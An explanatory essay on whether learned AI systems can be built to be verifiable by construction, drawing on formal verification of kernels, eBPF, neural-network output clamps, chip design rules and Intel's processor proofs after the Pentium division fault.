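# Can learned AI systems be confined to designs that are verifiable by construction?

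## What does verifiable by construction mean?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise statement of what it must do. Microprocessor makers have relied on it for decades, and developers of operating systems and compilers have used it more rarely. A system is verifiable by construction when its builders have kept to a restricted class of designs, chosen so that one proof covers every member or so that each member is easy to check. In post-hoc verification, someone tries to prove something about a finished design whose makers did not plan for a proof.

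Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) gets neither treatment. Developers train a system on data and then test it. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment, meaning that a system does what its builders intended, should follow from the system's architecture rather than be imposed afterwards on an arbitrary model. Their argument supports an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build AI from components with proven safety properties. Whether this can work depends on which properties people can prove, and about which designs. Microprocessors offer the longest record of such proofs, because their designers have both limited what they build and proved things about it.

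### Proofs and tests

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the valve opening is always between 0 and 100 per cent". Verification also needs a mathematical model of the system, because nobody can prove a theorem about a physical object directly. For a program, the model could be the source code together with rules for what each instruction does. A proof then shows that every behaviour of the model meets the specification, provided certain assumptions hold, such as that the memory keeps what the program writes to it.

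A tester, by contrast, runs the system on some inputs and looks at the results. Dijkstra (1970) showed in *Notes on Structured Programming* how small a share of the possible inputs this can cover. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would only ever perform a tiny fraction of them, but nobody knew in advance which. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. To show their absence, one has to look inside the mechanism and reason from its structure.

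His notes contain a small example of such reasoning. It starts with two numbers, *r* and *m*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *m*. A program halves *m* and then, if the new *m* is no larger than *r*, subtracts it from *r*. The condition 0 ≤ *r* < *m* still holds afterwards. After the halving, *r* is less than 2*m*, so if *m* ≤ *r*, the subtraction leaves *r* at least 0 and less than *m*. If *m* > *r*, the condition already holds. These two cases cover every pair of numbers, so the program can repeat the step any number of times without breaking the condition. Computer scientists call a condition an invariant if it holds at the start and every step preserves it.

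Proofs also depend on unproved assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that its C code behaves exactly as its specification prescribes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they took for granted, including that about 340 lines of assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the hardware model predicts. The logic must also be consistent, and the proof checker must work correctly. Together with the specification and the hardware model, these things form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to be meaningful.

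Experience with seL4 suggests that the problems left after verification are in the trusted base. The kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code have had no functional defect since the project completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code. The developers still test the verified code to check the specification, which may be precise and still not describe what they wanted.

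The trusted base is much larger when the specification concerns the physical world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the lander's software. They proved nothing about the landing, which a single defective transistor could still have ruined. To prove anything about the landing, they would have needed a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), and the proof would have been only as reliable as that model.

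### Three forms of the idea

Let *D* be the set of all designs that builders could make, and let *P*(*d*) mean that design *d* has the property they want. The builders agree to stay within a design subspace *S*, a restricted part of *D*. "By construction" can then refer to any of three arrangements:

1. **One theorem.** For every *d* in *S*, *P*(*d*) holds.
2. **A cheap check.** There is a fast procedure *C* for designs in *S*, and whenever *C* accepts *d*, *P*(*d*) holds.
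3. **An attached proof.** Each design *d* arrives with a proof *π*. There is a fast checker *K*, and whenever *K* accepts the pair (*d*, *π*), *P*(*d*) holds.

Both kinds of checker must be sound, meaning they never accept a design that lacks the property. They may well reject some designs that have it.

For example, a program without backward jumps executes each instruction at most once, so it always halts. This single theorem covers every such program, so nobody has to inspect programs individually.

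Linux uses a lightweight check for eBPF, a facility that lets users load small programs into the kernel, where a faulty one could do great damage. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two passes. The first rejects programs with loops, because unlimited loops might create an endless number of paths to check. (Later kernels also accept loops if the checker can establish a limit on them.) The second follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values that each register, or storage slot, can hold. If the program tests whether a value is greater than 8, the checker infers that the value is at least 9 on the "yes" branch. It allows the program to read a byte from a network packet only if the program has first checked that the packet is long enough.

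The idea of attaching a proof to a program goes back to Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it obeys the policy. Because the kernel checks the proof, nobody has to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof. A program that has been tampered with passes only if it is still safe. For Necula and Lee's packet filters, this one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed. Finding the proofs was the hard part, and Necula and Lee expected that no tool could fully automate it in general.

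Linux may end up combining the last two arrangements. In *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, Hao Sun proposed in November 2025 that when the kernel's own check is too coarse, a program outside the kernel should search for a proof and the kernel should only check it. Sun reports that 403 of 512 programs the kernel had rejected could then pass, so most of them had been safe. Many of these cases are probably alike, though. Alexei Starovoitov (2025) replied to Sun that he had looked through many of the failures in Sun's larger collection and that lots of them were similar.

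### Why not check everything?

People cannot build whatever programs they like and rely on one checker to verify them, though that would be simpler. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. Behaviour here means what a program does, not how its text looks.

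The standard argument, which Melo and colleagues put in terms of AI, starts by supposing that someone has a perfect verifier for the property "never produces a harmful output". A programmer could then write a program that runs this verifier on the program's own code and does the opposite of the verdict. The program produces a harmful output if the verifier passes it, and never does if the verifier fails it. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

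The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but this helps little in practice. A machine with *M* bits of memory has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states, and Melo and colleagues point out that checking them all would take a far larger machine, which would itself need checking.

The argument only rules out a verifier that works "for every program". A builder needs one that works for the programs builders are allowed to write. The contrary program in the argument has to run a whole verifier inside itself, and a sufficiently restricted language leaves no way to write it. Clocked digital circuits, which have a fixed number of memory bits, are one such restricted class. Restriction makes an answer possible in principle, but finding it can still take too long. Dijkstra's multiplier also had a finite number of cases, and checking them all would have taken 10,000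 years.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights. It processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. In symbols, a layer computes

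*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* hold the weights. The next layer takes *h* as its input. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so its output can be any number at all.

A network's weights are set by training, not written by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the network often performs well, including on inputs that were not among the examples. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from weights set this way.

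A network of this basic kind performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. Melo and colleagues note that this makes questions about it decidable, because if the input has *L* bits, one could in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. They also warn that loops can undo this. An agent that calls a language model repeatedly until it meets some goal may never stop, even though each call does. A guarantee about one output also may not hold for the whole sequence of outputs.

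The larger difficulty is that trained weights are hard to read as a design. In an ordinary program, the programmer can point to the line that limits the valve opening and explain its purpose, and a proof can use that line. A trained network has no such line. Its weights are whatever values reduced the error in training, and one weight may affect the response to thousands of different inputs. Dijkstra's advice to look at the structure helps little here, because a network that keeps the valve in range and one that does not can have identical layers and differ only in their weights.

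### A valve between 0 and 100

Suppose a network reads three sensors and sets a valve. The specification requires the valve to be between 0 and 100 per cent open. Each sensor outputs a 16-bit number, so there are 2<sup>48</sup> possible inputs, or about 280 trillion.

Suppose an engineer tests the network on 10,000 inputs and its output stays in range every time. If those inputs are a fair random sample of the ones the network will receive in use, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000. A controller that sets the valve once a second could still go out of range about 26 times a day. If a sensor breaks and delivers readings unlike any in the sample, the tests offer no assurance.

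A second option is a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions or proves that there are none. The engineer gives it the trained weights and has it search for an input that produces an opening below 0 or above 100. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A proof would cover all 280 trillion inputs, but only for these weights, so the engineer would have to run the solver again after any further training.

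The third option is to change the design. If *z* is the number that the network produces, a final layer can send the valve

*y* = min(100, max(0, *z*)).

This clamp turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 100 into 100. The result is always between 0 and 100 because max(0, *z*) is never negative and the clamp takes the smaller of that and 100. This proof holds for every input and any weights, even if the network was trained badly or not at all. This is the "one theorem" arrangement, with *S* as the class of all networks that end in the clamp. The proof still assumes that *z* is a number. Computer arithmetic has a special value called "not a number" for results such as zero divided by zero, and in some programming languages that value can pass through min and max unchanged.

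Control engineers have extended the clamp to more complicated limits, including ones that change with the input. They add a final layer that moves every forbidden output to a permitted one, which guarantees that the network respects the limits. The older approach of penalising violations during training does not guarantee this, as *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) points out. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) describes a final layer that fits on any trainable network, including transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *ShardNet* (2026) handles limits of a more irregular shape, and its guarantee also does not depend on how training turns out.

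None of this makes the valve setting right. A network that always opens the valve fully, whatever the sensors read, satisfies the specification even if full opening bursts a pipe. Ruling that out requires both a specification that covers pressure and a model of how pressure responds to the valve. *CAffNet* (2026), which describes another design with built-in limits, warns that its guarantees do not ensure that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate. The same problem arises in Melo and colleagues' proposal to pass every output of an AI system through a "judge" function and substitute a harmless output for any that the judge rejects. The system is then aligned by construction, but only by the judge's criteria, so the main difficulty becomes writing the judge.

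The clamp also erases any distinction the network was making between 101 and 500, because it turns both into the same command. For more general limits, *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) finds that existing methods trade smooth behaviour against strict compliance. Wu, Feng and colleagues report in *VEP* that eBPF's strict rules often force programmers to modify a program repeatedly before the checker accepts it. For systems that do more than set a valve, how strong are the properties that builders can obtain by construction, and what do they have to give up to get them?

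## How did chip designers limit themselves to designs they could check?

Since the 1970s, chip designers have agreed to avoid certain shapes, certain ways of wiring circuits and large parts of their own design languages. These restrictions let computers check some properties of chips with billions of transistors. Most of these properties concern whether a factory can make the chip, whether its signals arrive on time and whether a finished copy has defects. Far fewer designers have adopted restrictions that would also make the chip compute the right thing.

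### Layout rules

Engineers describe a chip to the factory as a stack of drawings, one for each layer of material. The factory cannot reproduce them exactly, so lines come out slightly too wide or too narrow, and each layer lands slightly off the one below. Design rules forbid drawings that these errors would ruin, mostly by setting minimum widths and distances. Lyon (1981) explains in *Simplified Design Rules for VLSI Layouts* that if the drawings obey these rules, then with high probability connected regions stay connected and separate regions stay separate.

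In *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, Conway (2012) recalls that a factory's layout rules often ran to 40 pages or more, and that layout designers used odd angles and curves to save space. In 1977 Conway, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, cut the rules to two pages. She expressed each distance as a multiple of a single length, λ (lambda), which could be set to suit any factory's process.

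In Lyon's account, λ is the largest possible error in a line's width or in its alignment with another layer. In the worst case the two errors add up, and edges on different layers shift by 2λ relative to each other. The rules therefore aim to ensure that no shift smaller than 2λ is obviously fatal. For example, where a line of polysilicon crosses a line of conducting silicon to form a transistor, the polysilicon has to extend 2λ past the silicon on both sides. If it didn't reach all the way across, current could flow around its end and the transistor would never switch off. Metal lines have to be 3λ wide rather than 2λ because they run over the uneven surface left by the earlier layers.

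A program can check such rules with simple geometry. On Conway's grid, all distances are whole multiples of λ and all edges are horizontal or vertical, so the program only has to compare each shape with its neighbours. The rules make layouts larger, and Conway called her first, one-page version "crude and non-optimal". But she saw little point in squeezing a layout when the number of transistors per chip was doubling about every two years. She thought it was better to finish early and move to the next process. Similarly, according to Xerox PARC's *Generalized Layout Rules*, the designers of Xerox's Dragon computer set a generous minimum width for one kind of region, partly because the factory did not normally inspect that layer closely.

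Industry kept design rules, but mostly not the simple ones. The reference page *Design rules* notes that engineers usually draw layouts using the detailed rules of one process. They also don't trust software to produce a correct layout the first time. Davis writes in *Correct by Construction and Other Myths* that layout programs use simplified models to be fast, so engineers have to check the result against more accurate models, adjust it and repeat, often many times. Davis worked for a company that sells checking software, but the description fits the second of the three arrangements above, a restricted class of designs that is easy to check.

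### One clock, no loops

The next restriction concerns timing. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit and changes it only when a clock signal ticks. Combinational logic connects the flip-flops and consists of gates whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. In a synchronous design, a clock controls all storage, and every loop in the circuit must pass through a flip-flop.

A loop without a flip-flop may have no stable value. For example, an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if a designer connects its output to its own input, the circuit oscillates. If every loop contains a flip-flop, the chip moves in steps. At each tick, the stored bits *s* and the inputs *x* determine the next stored bits, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *x*). Engineers can then prove invariants about the chip, as Dijkstra did about his program.

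This only works if the logic finishes before the next tick. Suppose the clock runs at 2 GHz, so it ticks every 0.5 nanoseconds (ns). A flip-flop needs 0.05 ns after a tick to put out its new value. The slowest route through the logic takes 0.35 ns, and the receiving flip-flop needs a steady input for 0.04 ns before the next tick. The requirement is

*t*<sub>clock-to-output</sub> + *t*<sub>logic</sub> + *t*<sub>setup</sub> ≤ *T*,

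and here 0.05 + 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.44 ns, which leaves 0.06 ns to spare.

Engineers find the slowest route with static timing analysis, which ignores what the circuit computes. Because the logic has no loops, a program can order the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed it. For each gate in turn, the program takes the latest time any input can change and adds the gate's delay to get the latest time the output can change. It handles each gate and each connection once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. A circuit with 10 million gates and 20 million connections takes about 30 million simple steps. Trying every input would be impractical, as it was for Dijkstra's multiplier, because a block with 64 inputs has 2<sup>64</sup> input patterns. A second pass finds the fastest routes to check that no signal arrives too early.

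Timing analysis is pessimistic because it ignores signal values. Suppose a signal passes through two stages, each with a slow branch of 0.25 ns and a fast branch of 0.05 ns. One control bit selects the slow branch in the first stage and the fast branch in the second, or vice versa, so the logic always takes 0.30 ns. The analysis adds the two slow branches and gets 0.50 ns, and with the flip-flops' 0.09 ns the circuit seems to miss its deadline. Engineers call the route through both slow branches a false path, because no signal can take it. They can redesign a circuit that was fine, or tell the program to ignore the route. If they are wrong about the route, a real fault gets through, so each exception becomes part of the trusted base, as do the delay figures.

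Synchronous design also reduces speed and uses extra power. The result of an addition that takes 0.2 ns still has to wait for the next tick, whereas a circuit without a clock could pass it on at once. The clock signal has to reach every flip-flop and uses power even when no data changes. Some functions need fewer gates if loops are allowed. The simple sum above applies only where both flip-flops follow the same clock. Signals that cross from one clock to another need special circuits and separate checks.

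### A language that describes only circuits

Engineers write a chip's logic as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which defines the registers and how their contents change at each clock tick. The usual languages, Verilog and its successor SystemVerilog, can describe much more than hardware, because Verilog began as a simulation language. A simulated circuit can wait exactly 5 ns, print a message or repeat something until a condition holds. Synthesis tools, which translate code into gates, accept only the parts of the language that correspond to hardware. They accept a loop, for instance, if they can determine in advance how many times it runs, because they build one copy of the loop's circuit for each pass. Linux limits loops in eBPF programs for a similar reason.

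Programmers lose many familiar ways of writing an algorithm, but every accepted design reduces to a fixed number of flip-flops, with one combinational function for each. Engineers can therefore check whether the gates still do what the RTL specifies, which they call equivalence checking.

Dave, Katelman and colleagues explain in *Verification of Microarchitectural Refinements in Rule-based Systems* that the usual method requires the designer or the tool to match each flip-flop in the RTL with one in the gate-level circuit. Let *f*(*s*, *x*) be the next state according to the RTL and *g*(*s*, *x*) the next state of the gates. A solver searches for stored bits *s* and inputs *x* for which *f* and *g* differ. If there are none and both circuits start in the same state, they will stay in the same state, because each tick preserves equality. The solver therefore has to consider only one tick,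 however long the chip will run. The method can raise false alarms, for example when *f* and *g* differ only in states that the chip never reaches.

Equivalence checking is probably the most successful use of proof in engineering. Intel ran it on the whole of each design before sending the design to the factory, and any design engineer could run the check, according to Seger's *Formal Hardware Verification* (2015). The check also had to be quick enough to repeat. Engineers on one Intel project changed 250,000 of its 3.5 million lines of RTL in a single week.

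The restriction has a drawback here too. If a route through the logic is too slow, the natural fix is to add a register in the middle. The new circuit gives the same answers one clock tick later, but its flip-flops no longer match those in the original, so the check fails. Dave and colleagues point out that these tools therefore help mainly late in a project, when the designers have settled the timing. Equivalence checking also takes the RTL as its specification, so if the RTL adds two numbers wrongly, gates that make the same error will pass the check.

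### Scan chains

Equivalence checking also cannot detect a manufacturing defect in a particular chip, such as a broken wire. The manufacturer has to test every chip for these defects, and designers limit themselves to designs that make this testing practical.

Suppose a chip contains a 64-bit counter and the manufacturer wants to know whether its highest bit works. If the counter starts from zero, that bit first changes after 2<sup>63</sup> ticks, which at 2 GHz takes about 146 years. Designers therefore put a selector in front of every flip-flop. In normal use, the selector passes on the result of the logic. In test mode, it passes on the value of the neighbouring flip-flop, so the flip-flops form one long chain. The tester shifts in any chosen state, one bit per tick, lets the chip run normally for one tick and then shifts the result out. For the counter, this takes 64 + 1 + 64 = 129 ticks.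 A program that chooses test patterns then only has to deal with combinational logic, and doesn't have to work out how the chip could reach a given state.

In a full-scan design, every flip-flop must be in the chain, and no logic may stop the clock or reset a flip-flop while the tester is moving bits. The selectors take up area and slow down every route. If a selector takes 0.02 ns, the spare time in the earlier example falls from 0.06 to 0.04 ns. Anyone who gets access to the chain can also read whatever the chip has stored, including secret keys.

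### Deriving hardware step by step

None of this shows that a processor executes its instructions correctly. Some researchers wanted to extend the approach to that question. An engineer would start from a short, clear description of what the circuit should do and transform it into hardware, with a proof for each step, instead of writing RTL and then looking for mistakes.

Seger's *Integrating Design and Verification* (2006) reported that the number of bugs found before manufacture had quadrupled with each of Intel's lead processor projects for 25 years, and that the next project might have tens of thousands. His answer was Intel's Integrated Design and Verification system (IDV), which let engineers apply transformations already known to be safe, such as moving a register across a gate, merging duplicate logic or changing how the circuit encodes its state. They could make any other change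 if the system could check a justification for it. IDV stored the proved steps, which linked the final layout to the original description.

Seger (2017), in *From Program to Mixed SW/HW Implementation*, describes three designs. The first was a graphics arithmetic unit, for which engineers turned 2,000 lines and 20 pages of tables into a layout of about 120,000 gates that met strict timing limits. The second had more than 250,000 transistors, and three designers did work that would normally have taken eight. Over 13 months they never had to change the high-level code to suit the implementation, and the design was in Intel's production flow for more than a year. The third was an integer multiplier described in under 300 lines, compared with over 3,000 for the existing RTL. Engineers derived both the existing version and a new one that was 20 per cent smaller, and IDV proved that both matched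 the description.

These examples come from Seger, IDV's inventor, who also reports that IDV "failed to be widely deployed inside Intel" and that the company eventually cancelled it. He attributes this to the change in working practice rather than to the technology. IDV merged the jobs of design engineer and verification engineer and required what he calls a completely different mentality. When he planned a successor for people who program reconfigurable chips, he listed as an advantage that they had no established style to tear down. IDV survives as open-source software in an academic project, which Seger (2022) calls a proof of concept in *Integrated Design and Verification*.

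### Bluespec, Kami and Kôika

Bluespec, a language that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1990s, restricts designers to describing behaviour as rules, each consisting of a condition and some changes to registers. A rule's changes happen all at once or not at all. The compiler lets many rules run in the same clock tick to make the chip fast, but only if the result is the same as if they had run one after another. Designers can therefore think about one rule at a time, without worrying that it will read another rule's partial changes.

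This also helps with the extra register that defeats equivalence checking. In Bluespec, a designer can split one rule into two and put a queue between them. Dave and colleagues built a tool that checks whether such a split adds any new behaviour, and it proved that a five-stage processor pipeline correctly refines a four-stage one. A careless split can introduce a subtle error. In one of their examples, a third rule reads two registers that the original design always updated together, and after the split it can read one new value and one old one.

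Bluespec reached products. Companies used it for a video data mover in set-top boxes, a display controller for handheld devices and an AI accelerator, according to *The Open-Source Bluespec bsc Compiler and Reusable Example Designs* by Schwartz, Sharma and colleagues, who worked for the company that sold the compiler until 2020. The compiler also rejects designs that improperly mix signals from different clocks. It guarantees that rules do not interfere with each other, but not that each rule is correct, so a Bluespec processor can still add wrongly. Designers also give up some control over timing, since the compiler decides which rules run in the same tick. Programmers often rewrite their code to nudge the compiler towards the timing they want, according to Bourgeat's *Specification and verification of sequential machines in rule-based hardware languages* (2023).

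*Kami* (Choi, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2017) goes further by putting a language like Bluespec inside Coq (now called Rocq), a program in which people write proofs and the computer checks them. A design is correct if a simpler specification allows every sequence of exchanges the design can have with the outside world. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind Kami, used it for a small embedded system in which a single theorem covers both the processor and its software. The processor designer SiFive then rewrote Kami "to make it practical to build provably correct chips". SiFive's description mentions no chip that it sold on this basis, and the public code was last updated in August 2020, according to the *Kami* page on Ecosyste.ms, a software index. The company may have continued the work in private.

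Proofs of this kind also take a lot of work to maintain. Bourgeat gives the example of replacing a queue that holds one item with a queue that holds two, in a processor already proved correct. An architect can see in two minutes that the change is harmless, but with earlier methods the proof would take days to repair. His own method proves each part separately to limit how much of the proof a change breaks. It proves only safety properties, so a processor that freezes still counts as correct.

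Kôika, Kami's successor at MIT, gives designers exact control over what happens in each tick, and its compiler comes with a proof that the translation to Verilog preserves the design's meaning. It supports the clearest exception to the pattern so far. *NoC-Out* (Kurze, Farka and Ertel, 2026) presents a generator for on-chip networks, the circuits that carry messages between the parts of a chip. One theorem guarantees that in every network the generator can produce, whatever its size and number of dimensions, each message that enters will eventually reach its destination, so users have nothing left to prove. Checking finished networks one by one would be far harder, since even a simplified two-by-two network carrying one-bit messages has 2<sup>36</sup> states.

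The generator also shows how restrictions can make efficient designs harder to build. If two Kôika rules conflict over a register, the later one has no effect in that tick. Kurze and colleagues found this restriction too strict for an efficient network, so they loosened the language. They then had to prove again that its compiler was correct, and their channels still hold only one message each.

### Why full correctness did not spread

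Most designers never changed their habits for such proofs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes one of the industry's most ambitious verification projects, yet it reports that formal verification often had "little influence over design style or decisions". Circuit designers optimised the RTL using what they knew about its operating conditions, often until it was "almost wrong". Such code works only because certain inputs never occur together, and the verifiers have to discover and prove every such fact.

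Power saving made this worse. The processor switched off the clock in idle parts of the circuit. If every clock had kept running, many facts about the inputs would have carried over automatically to the inside of the circuit. Because the designers were free to switch clocks off, Kaivola and colleagues had to do extra verification work and needed an invariant with roughly 800 parts.

More recent projects take both approaches. Vijayaraghavan (2025), in *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*, describes work at Google to specify CHERIoT, an instruction set for secure small devices, in a language inside Rocq. But the researchers who verified CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's processor for this instruction set, proved properties of an existing design, according to lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*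 (2025). Other researchers try to keep the benefits of refinement while letting engineers keep their tools. *Property Driven Development of a RISC-V CPU* describes a method in which engineers develop the RTL from a more abstract model and use commercial property checkers to confirm that the two still agree. *Granite* (2026) suggests using ordinary equivalence checkers to connect designs proved in Rocq to separately written RTL, since the two only have to agree over a single tick.

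The claim that restrictions spread for layout, timing and testing, but mostly not for full correctness, is true with a few exceptions. Culture and cost partly explain this, but the specifications probably matter as much. "No two wires touch by accident" and "every signal arrives before the next tick" apply to every chip, so one tool can serve the whole industry. Equivalence checking needs no new specification because the engineers have already written the RTL. But what a processor should compute is different for each instruction set, and somebody has to write it down precisely before anyone can prove that a design is correct. The on-chip networks fit this explanation because they all deliver messages, so one specification was enough for all of them.

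## What was proved about microprocessors, and at what cost?

Chip makers have used proof mostly on arithmetic circuits. Intel began using it seriously after a division fault in its Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. By 2009 an Intel team had verified one of the main parts of a processor with about as much work as testing it would have taken. Other companies have verified some control circuits and some of the small programs stored inside chips. Researchers have verified a few small processors completely, but nobody seems to have done this for a fast processor like those in laptops and servers.

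### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that a Pentium sometimes gave wrong answers when it divided. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, explains why. The chip did long division, but in base 4 and with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Let *d* be the divisor and *p* the remainder so far. The chip used the leading bits of both to look up the next digit *q* in a table, and then computed a new remainder:

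*p*′ = 4(*p* − *qd*).

This works only if *p* stays between −8*d*/3 and 8*d*/3. The largest number the remaining digits can express is 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so they cannot account for a larger remainder. The condition is an invariant, like the one in Dijkstra's program, and a correct table preserves it.

Five cells of the Pentium's table contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Suppose the divisor *d* is slightly less than 1.5, which means the remainder *p* must stay below 4, and *p* has reached 3.99. With the correct digit, 2, the next remainder is about 4 × (3.99 − 3) = 3.96, which is still within the limit. With the digit 0, it is 4 × 3.99 = 15.96, and no later digits can correct the error.

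The chip rarely used these cells. Edelman proves that the chip could reach a bad cell only from the one directly below it in the table, and only if the divisor had 1s in the fifth to tenth places after the binary point. Intel put the odds of an error at 1 in 9 billion for random numbers. But Tim Coe, a designer of arithmetic circuits who worked out the chip's method from reported errors, pointed out that some numbers were far more at risk than others. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* gives his estimate that divisors such as 2.9999995 failed about once in 200,000 divisions. Rounding errors can easily turn a 3 into a number like that.

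Testers had little reason to check the five missing cells. Edelman quotes the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who observed that nobody writes a test for a table cell they believe the chip can never reach. Intel blamed a faulty script for dropping the five cells. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), based on a close study of the chip's circuits, concludes instead that a mathematical mistake left out 16 cells, only five of which caused errors.

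Intel agreed to replace the chips and in January 1995 announced a charge of $475 million, as the Intel engineer John O'Leary (2016) recalls in *Chips with Confidence*. He also cites a 2003 estimate that a similar fault would have cost $12 billion by then, because Intel was selling so many more processors.

Intel had been paying for academic research on formal verification since 1990. In early 1995 it set up its own research group, which began by proving properties of individual blocks in the floating-point unit of its next processor, the Pentium Pro. By 1998 the group had verified the whole unit, and Intel's product teams have used the technology since 1999.

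### How symbolic simulation works

Intel's main method is symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each input of a circuit and computes the outputs. A symbolic simulator puts a symbol on each input instead and computes a formula for each output.

An ordinary simulator needs four runs to cover every case of a circuit that adds two bits. A symbolic simulator puts *p* on one input and *q* on the other, and computes the carry as "*p* and *q*" and the sum as "*p* or *q* but not both". If the specification gives the same formulas, the circuit is correct in all four cases. A single symbolic run on an adder with two 64-bit inputs covers 2<sup>128</sup> cases.

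But formulas can become enormous. Intel's tools store them as binary decision diagrams, which are like flow charts that test one input bit at a time, always in the same order, and end in 0 or 1. The tools merge identical parts of each diagram. After that, two formulas whose bits are tested in the same order have the same diagram if and only if they always give the same answer, so they are easy to compare.

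The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order in which it tests the inputs. Suppose a circuit checks whether two 64-bit numbers *a* and *b* are equal. If the diagram tests the first bit of *a*, then the first bit of *b*, then the second bit of each, and so on, it only has to record whether any pair has differed so far, and it contains fewer than 200 tests. If it tests all of *a* first, it needs a separate branch for each of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible values of *a*. For multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits in any order.

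Engineers can shrink the problem by telling the simulator to treat some signals as unknown, written X. An "and" gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown input makes no difference, but with inputs 1 and X it outputs X. If the result is still correct with some signals set to X, it is correct whatever those signals are. But the method can fail to prove something true. For example, a signal combined with itself in an "either but not both" gate always gives 0, but if the signal is X, the simulator outputs X because it doesn't track that both inputs are the same signal. Kaivola and colleagues report that automatic ways of choosing where to put the Xs solved most of their problems with size.

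Multipliers need another step. A person who multiplies 23 by 47 on paper works out 23 × 7 and 23 × 40 and adds the results. A hardware multiplier does something similar. It splits the number *B* into small digits *b<sub>n</sub>*, so that *B* is the sum of *b<sub>n</sub>*2<sup>*kn*</sup> for some fixed *k*, and multiplies *A* by each digit. Intel's engineers use symbolic simulation to check that the circuit computes each of these partial products correctly and then adds them correctly. They use a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments, for the algebra:

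Σ(*Ab<sub>n</sub>*)2<sup>*kn*</sup> = *A* × Σ*b<sub>n</sub>*2<sup>*kn*</sup> = *AB*.

This lets them connect the gates to a specification written simply as multiplication. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* describes a similar proof for floating-point multiplication, including rounding.

A symbolic simulation covers a fixed number of clock ticks. That is enough for a pipeline, where data comes out a few ticks after it goes in, but not for control logic, whose behaviour depends on stored bits that may reflect everything the chip has done since it was switched on. To verify control logic, engineers need invariants, which are properties that hold at every tick. Suppose four stored bits determine which of four units may send data, and the circuit misbehaves if two of the bits are 1 at once. The engineer proposes the invariant "exactly one of the four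 bits is 1" and checks that it holds after the chip starts up. The simulator then starts from an arbitrary state that satisfies the invariant and runs for one tick to check that the invariant still holds. The first attempt often fails because the invariant depends on other facts about the circuit, which the engineer has to find and add.

### The Pentium 4

The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, was the first processor for which Intel used proof on a large scale. The design had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL. The team knew it could not verify the whole design, so it focused mainly on the floating-point units and the instruction-decoding logic, because faults in these areas had reached finished chips before.

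For most properties outside arithmetic, the engineers used model checkers, which explore the states that a circuit can reach. According to Schubert, these could handle only pieces of logic with a few hundred inputs and stored bits. Engineers therefore had to split properties into smaller ones, in one case hundreds of them.

By the time Intel sent the design to the factory, the team had more than 10,000 proofs and engineers had found 7,855 logic bugs. They found just over 100 of those bugs by proof and almost all the rest by testing and reading the code. Proof would have been a poor use of effort if the aim had been to find as many bugs as possible.

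But Intel believed that its other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of those bugs. In one of them, the multiplier rounded certain results incorrectly. Random numbers would trigger this about once in 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiplications, so a chip doing a billion random multiplications a second would take around 16,000 years to hit it. All of Intel's simulation before manufacture covered about 240 billion clock ticks, or four minutes of running time on a 1 GHz processor. Intel thought that either this bug or a similar one in the adder could have led to another recall.

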